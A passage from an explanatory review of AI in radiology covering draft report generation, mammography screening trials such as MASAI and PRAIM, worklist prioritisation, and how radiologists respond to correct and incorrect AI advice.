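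Invented findings are often harmless, but some would change treatment. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in reports, intending all of them to matter clinically, and four radiologists graded the ones they found. The radiologists considered 71% of the invented findings insignificant. In one case from *MRI2Rep* (2026), a study of liver MRI drafts, the model described two active tumours where there was only scarring from earlier treatment. Two radiologists in that study accepted 75% and 70% of the drafts, compared with 95% and 100% of the original reports.

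Drafts for harder cases can contain far more errors. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes an exploratory check of 22 drafts, of which 15 missed a major finding and 13 contained incorrect or unsupported content. Reviewers also noted drafts that put findings in the wrong place or on the wrong side.

### Do drafts save time without losing accuracy?

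The most informative evidence comes from routine care at Northwestern, where radiologists used drafts for 11,980 radiographs between November 2023 and April 2024. Huang and colleagues compared these with the same number that the same radiologists had read before they started using drafts. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and rated the two groups equally accurate. Later corrections were similarly rare, with 17 among the aided reports and 16 among the unaided ones.

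The study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose whether to use the draft for each radiograph, which may have made the result look better than it should. A sample of 800 is also too small to rule out a slight loss of accuracy. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes a conference presentation of a follow-up study that found a larger saving. Across 52,230 CT examinations at Northwestern, drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter of the time, with no change in the rate of corrections.

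Sridharan and colleagues found a much bigger effect. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest radiographs unaided, then reported them again at least four weeks later with the Singapore system. Their median time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for radiographs that the system classed as normal. But the unaided session always came first, and the two sessions used different software to record the times.

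The study did not test accuracy, so its figures on editing are hard to interpret. The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 46.7% of cases but added one in only 3.1%. The software may have flagged nearly everything that mattered, or the radiologists may have focused on its list and searched less for findings it had missed.

Some of the time saved in such studies may have little to do with AI. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues asked six residents and two medical students in Aachen to report 35 chest radiographs in three ways. Free text took 88 seconds per image, an empty template with a menu for each finding took 37, and the same template filled in by the AI took 25. The template alone accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved.

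The AI's answers improved accuracy. Readers' agreement with an expert panel was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the empty template and 0.71 with the prefilled one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.81 by itself, so the readers must have changed some correct answers to wrong ones. But it was trained on radiographs from the same hospital and might do less well elsewhere.

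The benefit also depends on the type of examination. Wang and colleagues had six junior and mid-level radiologists draft CT reports with and without Astra, and senior colleagues scored the reports blind. For chest CT, Astra reduced the average time from 380 to 272 seconds for the juniors and from 539 to 373 seconds for the mid-level radiologists. For abdominal CT, the mid-level radiologists saved only 28 seconds out of 443, but both groups' reports scored about 11% higher for completeness. Astra suggested small findings that the radiologists might have missed, and checking them took up much of the time the draft had saved.

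Drafts also affect individual readers differently. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), drafts made one radiologist 27% faster and a second 11% faster, while a third took 9% longer. The overall change, from 114 to 105 seconds, was not statistically significant.

Five radiologists performed better when they read 758 chest radiographs with draft reports from AIRead, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. Their reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and their sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review that gives these figures, notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the developer.

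The same lead researcher tested another model, KARA-CXR, with five radiologists and 756 radiographs. Reading time fell by about a quarter. As the study went on, the radiologists also approved a growing share of drafts without changes. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* links this to growing confidence. Unless the later drafts were better, the radiologists were either checking less strictly, which would be worse for patients, or had stopped making unnecessary changes, which would be better for them.

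### Aidoc's and Harrison.ai's drafting tools

The breakthrough designations for Aidoc's and Harrison.ai's drafting software are not FDA clearance. A company can request a designation before it applies to sell a device. The device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition, and meet at least one further criterion. Designation gives the company more contact with FDA experts and priority review, but the device must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* reports 1,320 designations up to 30 June 2026 and 210 marketing authorisations, or 16%. Some of the other devices are still in development, so the final share may be higher.

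Aidoc's tool, First Read, received its designation in June 2026. The designation covers only four life-threatening findings, but the company told MedTech Dive that it expects the tool to draft text on more than 100 findings in chest radiographs, and that a radiologist must sign every report. Aidoc describes First Read as investigational and neither cleared nor approved.

Harrison.ai uses the same terms for its software, which drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history. In the company's pilot study, the drafts cut reporting time by 49%. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* reports that, in the company's internal tests, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That percentage doesn't count abnormalities that the drafts missed or invented.

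Both companies have other products with a breakthrough designation that the FDA has cleared, so a headline about a cleared Aidoc or Harrison.ai device may not be about a drafting tool. A third drafting tool, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' Cognita CXR, also has the designation, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. The FDA has cleared at least one chest radiograph product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. That product detects and locates abnormalities, but the radiologist still writes the report (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

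## When the output reaches the reader, and who reads what

A department chooses when to show radiologists the software's output. Seeing a box around the 62-year-old woman's nodule on opening the film puts a radiologist in a different position from seeing it only after calling the film normal. The department can also use the software's score to decide how many people read the examination.

### Five possible orders

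| When or how the software acts | What the reader judges independently | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| After the reader's verdict | The whole examination | A full reading, plus a second look if the software disagrees |
| Alongside the image, from the start | Nothing for certain | One reading, longer if there are many marks to check |
| Before the image, as a score or tag in the worklist | Where to look, but not how suspicious to be | One reading, often a short one after a reassuring tag |
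| As one of two independent readers | The whole examination | One human reading instead of two, plus time to settle disagreements |
| As a sorter that sets the number of readers | The whole examination, if the score stays hidden | One reading for most examinations and two for the rest |

An alert shown after the reader has committed to an answer protects their initial judgement, although it doesn't shorten the first reading. Marks shown from the start need no extra step, but nobody can tell afterwards what the reader would have noticed without them.

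Screening programmes can combine these orders. In two large studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, readers saw a general rating of the examination first and the suspicious areas only after they had looked for themselves.

### Software as one of two readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised cancer detection by 4%. Two radiologists and the software read each woman's mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the software's result, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0% to 9% for this increase. One radiologist with the software therefore did about as well as two radiologists, and possibly a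 little better.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) notes that two radiologists and the software together did better than two radiologists alone. This arrangement does not reduce the number of readings radiologists do.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) provides limited evidence that software and human readers miss different cancers. Of 95 cancers, 15 were missed by at least one first reader and eight by the software. Four of those 15 appeared as an asymmetry or a patch of denser tissue, and the software missed no cancers of this type in this set.

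When the radiologist and the software disagree, someone has to arbitrate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* simulated this step using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two English centres. Twenty-two readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. With AI as the second reader, sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior to those of two human readers, meaning they were not worse by more than an agreed margin of 5%. The arbitrators corrected many of the software's false alarms but also overruled it on some women who were later found to have cancer.

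Arbitration also uses some of the time saved. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software in five UK screening services. Reading time fell by 32% rather than by half. When the researchers then ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. A human second reader would not need this recalibration at each site, although human readers differ too.

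### The MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the reading procedure.

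Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. The radiologists had instructions to recall any woman whose examination was in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

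In both groups, radiologists could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two colleagues. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read.

Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

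| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

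In MASAI, the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. A scheme that gives every examination one or two readers can't reduce readings much further, because using one reader for every examination would only halve them. A trial summarised by France's Institut national du cancer cut the workload by 63.6%, but only by leaving low-risk examinations without a human reader, and recalls rose by 14.8%. MASAI counted readings rather than minutes, so the saving in working time could be smaller if radiologists took longer over each examination when reading alone.

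Cancer detection was 29% higher in the AI group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so only seven more women without cancer had to come back for tests. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones. The radiologists often disagreed with the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% for risk despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them.

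### Why the trial did not prove a fall in interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the double-reading rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its target. But the interval includes 1, meaning no difference, and extends to 18% more interval cancers with AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

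The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If both groups had received identical care, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%. But Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction the trial achieved.

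The statistically significant rise in sensitivity does not contradict this. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening, divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if it prevents no interval cancers. With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78%.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding such harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis. Low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis, did not increase, with three in each group. However, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses included overdiagnosis or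 breast cancer deaths as an outcome. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 over 20 mm, against 48) and fewer aggressive ones, but the researchers reported these numbers only descriptively.

Non-inferiority is still valuable, because a programme short of radiologists could cut its readings by over two-fifths without a large rise in interval cancers.

### Sorting and marking in one package

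MASAI can't show which part of the software's output increased cancer detection, because it had only two groups and the AI group received the sorting, the visible score, the marks and the recall instruction together. Sorting removed the second reader from more than nine in ten examinations, which alone would probably have caused some cancers to be missed. If so, the other parts must have more than made up for that loss.

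Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence the readers. A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations may recall fewer healthy women, and one who sees a high score may take a faint sign more seriously. A trial could separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks by adding two groups. In one, the software would sort the examinations but radiologists would see neither scores nor marks. In the other, two radiologists would read every examination with marks.

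Comparisons with other studies offer only hints. ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study, which used AI differently, found that detection rose by 4–5%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger increase could be due to showing radiologists the software's information while they read, or to the different software. Practice may also have mattered, since the increase was only about 20% among the first 80,000 women. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies of about a million examinations and found that detection with AI was on average the same as with double reading (ratio 1.01). The ratio was 1.02 for designs that used AI to sort examinations. MASAI's 29% is therefore unusually high, and other programmes should not count on it.

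### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

Radiologists at 12 German mammography screening sites could decide for each examination whether to use AI software from Vara, a Berlin company. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at these sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the co-authors worked for Vara.

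Vara's software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, and the tag appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software used what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net, which showed nothing until the radiologist had assessed the examination. If the radiologist called it unsuspicious, the software raised an alert and showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could keep or change the verdict.

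Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the women concerned, 204 had cancer, or one for every 11 alerts. By comparison, early mammography software produced thousands of false marks for each additional cancer found. The safety net avoids many interruptions because it issues no alert when the radiologist has already found the examination suspicious. A second radiologist also read each examination and might have found some of the 204 cancers without the safety net. Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal.

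After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. In situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, accounted for more than half of the additional detections. Results for interval cancers were not yet available, so the study can't show how many of these detections helped the women.

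The adjustment matters because the radiologists' choices made the two groups different. They could see the normal tag when they decided which viewing software to use. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then returned to their usual one for the rest. Their usual viewer could enlarge all four images at once, which Vara's could not do at first, and made it easier to show their annotations at consensus conferences with colleagues who didn't use Vara. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group had more than its share of suspicious examinations, so AI would look worse at finding cancer.

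Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis plan. They estimated the probability that a radiologist would read each examination with AI, based on who the readers were and whether the examination had a normal tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. Before weighting, detection was 8% higher with AI (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 6.0) and the recall rate was 16% higher (44.5 compared with 38.4). After weighting, the increase in detection was larger and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI.

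The researchers tested the adjustment in several ways. In one test, they compared groups whose detection rates should not have differed because of AI, and the adjusted rates differed by only 0.8%. But the adjustment can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded. A randomised trial such as MASAI doesn't need it, so MASAI is the stronger evidence on whether AI caused the increase. PRAIM is better evidence that the increase can occur across many hospitals, because it had 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine, while MASAI had 16 radiologists and one make. However, for 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two readers used the software.

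PRAIM can't show how much time the software saved. The median reading time in Vara's viewer was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a safety-net rating, and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. The researchers could not measure times in the control group, and normal examinations are probably quicker to read even without a tag.

Most newer evidence on mammography comes from studies other than randomised trials. Of the eight comparisons of AI-supported and standard reading in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, only MASAI randomised women. AI-STREAM, a prospective study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. The review also pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but advises against using the pooled result because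 the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

### Worklist order and time to treatment

Sorting a worklist affects only the order in which radiologists read scans. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a systematic review of 38 studies, in which software that moved scans up the list cut the time to a report by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notice cut it by 7.6%. Hospitals often introduce sorting along with other changes. Sridharan and colleagues found faster turnaround in Singapore, but could not separate the effect of the sorted worklist from those of report templates and direct case assignment.

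A faster report helps the patient only if the next step in care also happens sooner. This is most likely in stroke. Thrombectomy, in which doctors use a catheter to remove a clot blocking a large artery in the brain, works better the earlier it begins. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a cluster randomised trial from 2023, found that treatment started 11 minutes sooner with detection software among 243 patients.

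Non-randomised studies also report faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one in which the stroke team was notified 22 minutes sooner and treatment began 23 minutes sooner, so the initial time saving seems to have lasted. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 84 patients treated before a hospital installed such software with 138 treated afterwards, and reports an improvement. One of the authors works for the software's maker, and other changes at the hospital over the four years studied could have contributed to the improvement.

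Suspected lung cancer is different, because a patient may wait weeks for a scan and a clinic appointment. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial with 93,326 chest radiographs requested by family doctors at five English hospital trusts. Each trust randomly turned prioritisation on or off each day. Radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the software's marks every day, so LungIMPACT isolates the effect of sorting, which MASAI can't do.

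| Median time from chest radiograph | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan (any) | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report differed by more than chance would explain. At one of these hospitals, the 62-year-old woman might have had her result half a day earlier and then waited just as long for her CT scan. Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to include worklist prioritisation when they install chest radiograph software for these patients.

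An earlier study by members of the same team suggests that patients are diagnosed sooner when radiographers report each film immediately and send those with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 days under routine reporting. In LungIMPACT, the software could move a film up the queue but couldn't make a CT scanner available, and the hospitals did only 172 CT scans on the same day as the radiograph, split almost equally between the two groups.

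Some of the longest delays in LungIMPACT occurred when the software flagged a radiograph but the report was normal. This happened to 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. Their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, compared with 38 days when the software flagged the radiograph and the report was also abnormal. Many of these cancers may have been hard or impossible to recognise on the film, and the researchers knew of only a few definite reporting errors. Moving their radiographs up the queue would not have helped these patients, because a radiologist who opens the film sooner can still dismiss the flag.

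## How readers respond to right and wrong advice

Readers can lose the benefit of software by dismissing good advice, as happened with some flagged radiographs in LungIMPACT. They can also follow bad advice when they would have done better alone. Whether the software helps overall depends on how often its advice is good or bad and how readers respond in each case.

### The arithmetic of aided accuracy

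If p is the software's accuracy, meaning the share of cases it gets right, then:

aided accuracy = p × (readers' accuracy when the software is right) + (1 − p) × (readers' accuracy when it is wrong)

Suppose readers are correct 82% of the time unaided and 90% aided on cases the software gets right, but 60% unaided and 35% aided on cases it gets wrong. Their unaided accuracy is lower on the second group because images that software misreads are often hard for people too. If the software is right in 90% of cases, their overall accuracy is 79.8% without it and 84.5% with it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points.

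Right advice adds 8 points and wrong advice subtracts 25, so the software must be right more than about 76% of the time (25/33) to help readers overall. At 70%, readers would lose 1.9 points on average by using it.

Readers' average accuracy can improve even when a program makes them less accurate on some types of image. For example, a program might be right on 90% of a hospital's radiographs but only 70% of those taken at the bedside in intensive care. It would then make readers less accurate in intensive care while the hospital's overall accuracy improved.

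The formula also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. A hospital that cares more about one of them can calculate separately for patients with and without the disease, replacing p with sensitivity for the first group and specificity for the second.

A full calculation requires readers' accuracy with and without the software, both when its advice is right and when it is wrong. Taib and colleagues measured part of this in mammography, for cancers that the software had missed. Many experiments report accuracy for both right and wrong advice, but only for readers using the software.

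### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, is the source of the 80% and 20% figures for trainees given earlier. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast findings. Each mammogram had a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

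*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a larger experiment led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated assistant. The advice was correct for six radiographs and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly supported the diagnosis, while others saw a typical image of the suggested disease from another patient.

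| Readers and type of advice | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Expected accuracy with software that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 73.7% |
| Mammography, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.7% |
| Mammography, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 78.6% |
| Chest radiographs, with boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% | 85.9% |
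| Chest radiographs, with example images | 85.3% | 26.1% | 79.4% |

The last column applies the formula to the two columns before it. Its figures hold only if readers would treat a wrong suggestion the same way when errors are rarer, and they might well check less carefully. For each percentage point increase in the software's error rate, inexperienced mammography readers would lose 0.6 percentage points of accuracy and very experienced readers a little under 0.4.

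These figures include no unaided readings, so they can't show whether the advice helped overall or how many of the wrong answers it caused. In the lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' diagnoses matched 93 of 120 wrong predictions by the software, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had already been wrong without it.

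### Why a box persuades

Physicians in the chest radiograph experiment agreed with both right and wrong advice faster when it came with a box. Compared with example images, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance. If both differences are real, boxes would give higher average accuracy than example images with any software that is right more than a quarter of the time.

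A box saves the reader from searching the whole film for the evidence. Looking inside it is a good way to check whether anything is there, but a poor way to check what it is. If the advice is right, the evidence is inside the box, and a glance confirms it. If the advice is wrong, there is usually still something inside the box, because the software responded to something. For example, the software might draw a box around a hazy patch and label it pneumonia when part of the lung has collapsed, and the reader might see the haze and accept the diagnosis.

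This may explain the results of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, with and without software that marks suspected ones. Some marks were false, including one on a funnel-shaped widening where an artery branches off and one on an artery that divides and rejoins. Both are harmless variants, but a reader who looks at the mark sees an unusual vessel. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and seven of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

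AI output can also make readers more certain without prompting them to re-examine the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a mammogram reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as they cited trusting the AI more than their own judgement, but trust in the AI was the main reason when they changed only their confidence.

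### Whether radiologists combine the evidence correctly

A wrong suggestion is an extreme case. Most AI output is a probability that the reader should weigh against other evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) tested how well radiologists do this. 227 radiologists assessed chest radiographs from a pool of 324 patients, with or without AI probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference answers.

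The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy did not improve on average, though it rose when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

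Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a version of the odds calculation described earlier, in which the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio raised to a power b. If b is less than 1, the reader gives the software too little weight, which they call automation neglect, and if b is greater than 1, the reader gives it too much. The model also allows for the reader mistakenly treating the software's output as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same image. In the version that best fits the data, radiologists underweight the AI and ignore this overlap.

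The combined effect can be in either direction. In the earlier example, a nodule has a 20% chance of cancer and the flag has a published likelihood ratio of 9. If b is 0.5, the radiologist treats the 9 as a 3 and arrives at a 43% chance of cancer.

| What the flag really adds, given what the radiologist has seen | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent evidence (ratio 9) | 69% | 43% |
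| Partly overlapping evidence (ratio 3) | 43% | 43% |
| Nothing new (ratio 1) | 20% | 43% |

In the first row, the radiologist is too cautious but still better off than without the software. In the second, the two mistakes cancel out. In the third, the software has made the estimate worse. Underweighting alone can't make an estimate worse, because the estimate still moves in the right direction, only less than it should.

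Ignoring the overlap can even lead the radiologist to adjust their suspicion in the wrong direction. If 10% of patients have a disease, a score of 40% should normally raise suspicion. But if the radiologist has already seen something alarming on the film, the same score may be a reason to lower it.

The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and the main results cover two broad groups of chest findings. Newer software would presumably give fewer intermediate probabilities, but readers would still have to account for the overlap.

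### Who benefits from the software

The mammography and aneurysm experiments suggest that experience protects readers against wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with written breast imaging cases, found the same among trainees. Misleading estimates nearly halved diagnostic accuracy for malignant cases among early-stage residents. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones.

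In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from Agarwal's experiment across 15 chest findings. On a 100-point scale of error, the software made some radiologists up to 1.3 points worse and others up to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and accuracy without the software all failed to predict who would benefit. These results do not support giving the software mainly to experienced readers, or mainly to weaker ones on the assumption that they have more to gain.

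Measuring radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI on the same cases can make weaker readers seem to gain more than they do. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases through bad luck will probably do better on them the second time, with or without software. Yu and colleagues found that weaker readers seemed to gain the most when skill and benefit were measured on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases for each. The size of the AI's error on a case was a much better guide than the reader's skill to whether the AI helped.

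Yu's finding is compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. Inexperienced readers may lose more when the software is wrong but also gain more when it is right, and these extra losses and gains could roughly cancel out over a mix of cases.

### Prostate MRI readers who keep their first answer

Readers can also rely on software too little. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to diagnose 75 prostate MRI scans with biopsy-confirmed answers. The radiologists gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final diagnosis. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, but the AI alone scored 69.3%.

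On average, each radiologist initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 scans and switched to its answer on fewer than five of them. On the other 18 or so, the radiologist was right only 44% of the time. Radiologists would have done better if they had always followed the AI, and better still if they had rejected its answer only when it was wrong.

A majority vote of the eight aided radiologists scored 73.3%, which was better than the AI, but few hospitals could spare eight radiologists for one scan. In a second session with 100 scans, the vote scored 75% and the AI 76%.

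*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) found even less effect with a commercial Siemens product. Six readers assessed scans from 100 patients, first unaided and then immediately afterwards with the software. They changed their suspicion score in only 35 of 600 readings, and residents made 19 of the changes. The area under the curve was 0.86 without the software and 0.87 with it, a difference chance could easily explain. Readers lowered a suspicious score in 15 readings, five of which were of patients with significant cancer. They raised an unsuspicious score in eight readings, only one of which was of a patient with cancer.

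The 61-reader prostate study described earlier had a better result, with gains in both sensitivity and specificity. The studies used different software and different readers, and the readers may also have differed in how willing they were to change an answer.

### Who decides which advice was right

Every accuracy figure depends on which answers researchers treat as correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much this matters. In their study, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee radiographs, once with AI and once without. The researchers randomised the order of the two sessions, which were 28 days apart.

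AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels in the public database that supplied the images. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then regraded the 50 images and judged 23 to be indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI, an increase that could be due to chance, according to the main analysis. The students accepted wrong advice in 15.6% of decisions when all 50 images were scored by the original labels, but in 7.8% when the 27 were scored by the panel's grades.

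Much of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images. Judged against the original labels, the AI's output led students to change a wrong answer to a right one 116 times on these images, and to do the reverse 26 times. But the AI had learned from labels in the same database, so the students may have been moving towards the database's labelling conventions rather than getting better at finding arthritis.

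The panel members often disagreed with each other, so their grades are not necessarily more correct. The students' behaviour is also weak evidence of how radiologists respond to advice. But the scoring problem applies to radiologists too, wherever the software and the test of its usefulness rely on the same labels. Studies that use biopsy results, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, are less prone to this problem.

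### Testing the proposed remedies

*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists safeguards for AI-aided reading, including an independent first reading, marks the reader can switch off, probabilities that express uncertainty, and a record of each time the reader overrules the software. Radiology studies have tested some of these directly, with mostly modest results.

Asking for a diagnosis before showing the AI output preserves the reader's own judgement and gives the hospital a record of it. It also takes time. In Chen's study, the median time per scan was 123 seconds for the first diagnosis and 145 seconds including the AI step. The prostate studies suggest that readers who have already given a diagnosis rarely change it, which protects them from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice. Late advice can still help, however. In PRAIM, radiologists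 accepted more than a thousand safety-net alerts, some for women who had cancer.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't seem to make people read more carefully. In Baltay's study, students first filled in a checklist of features and gave a diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer. Judged by the database labels, 60.4% of these diagnoses were correct, the same as in the session without AI.

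**Showing the AI's confidence.** Readers should give less weight to an uncertain prediction. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw the AI's probabilities, after training that included 50 example cases, but predictions in the middle of the probability range still made their performance worse.

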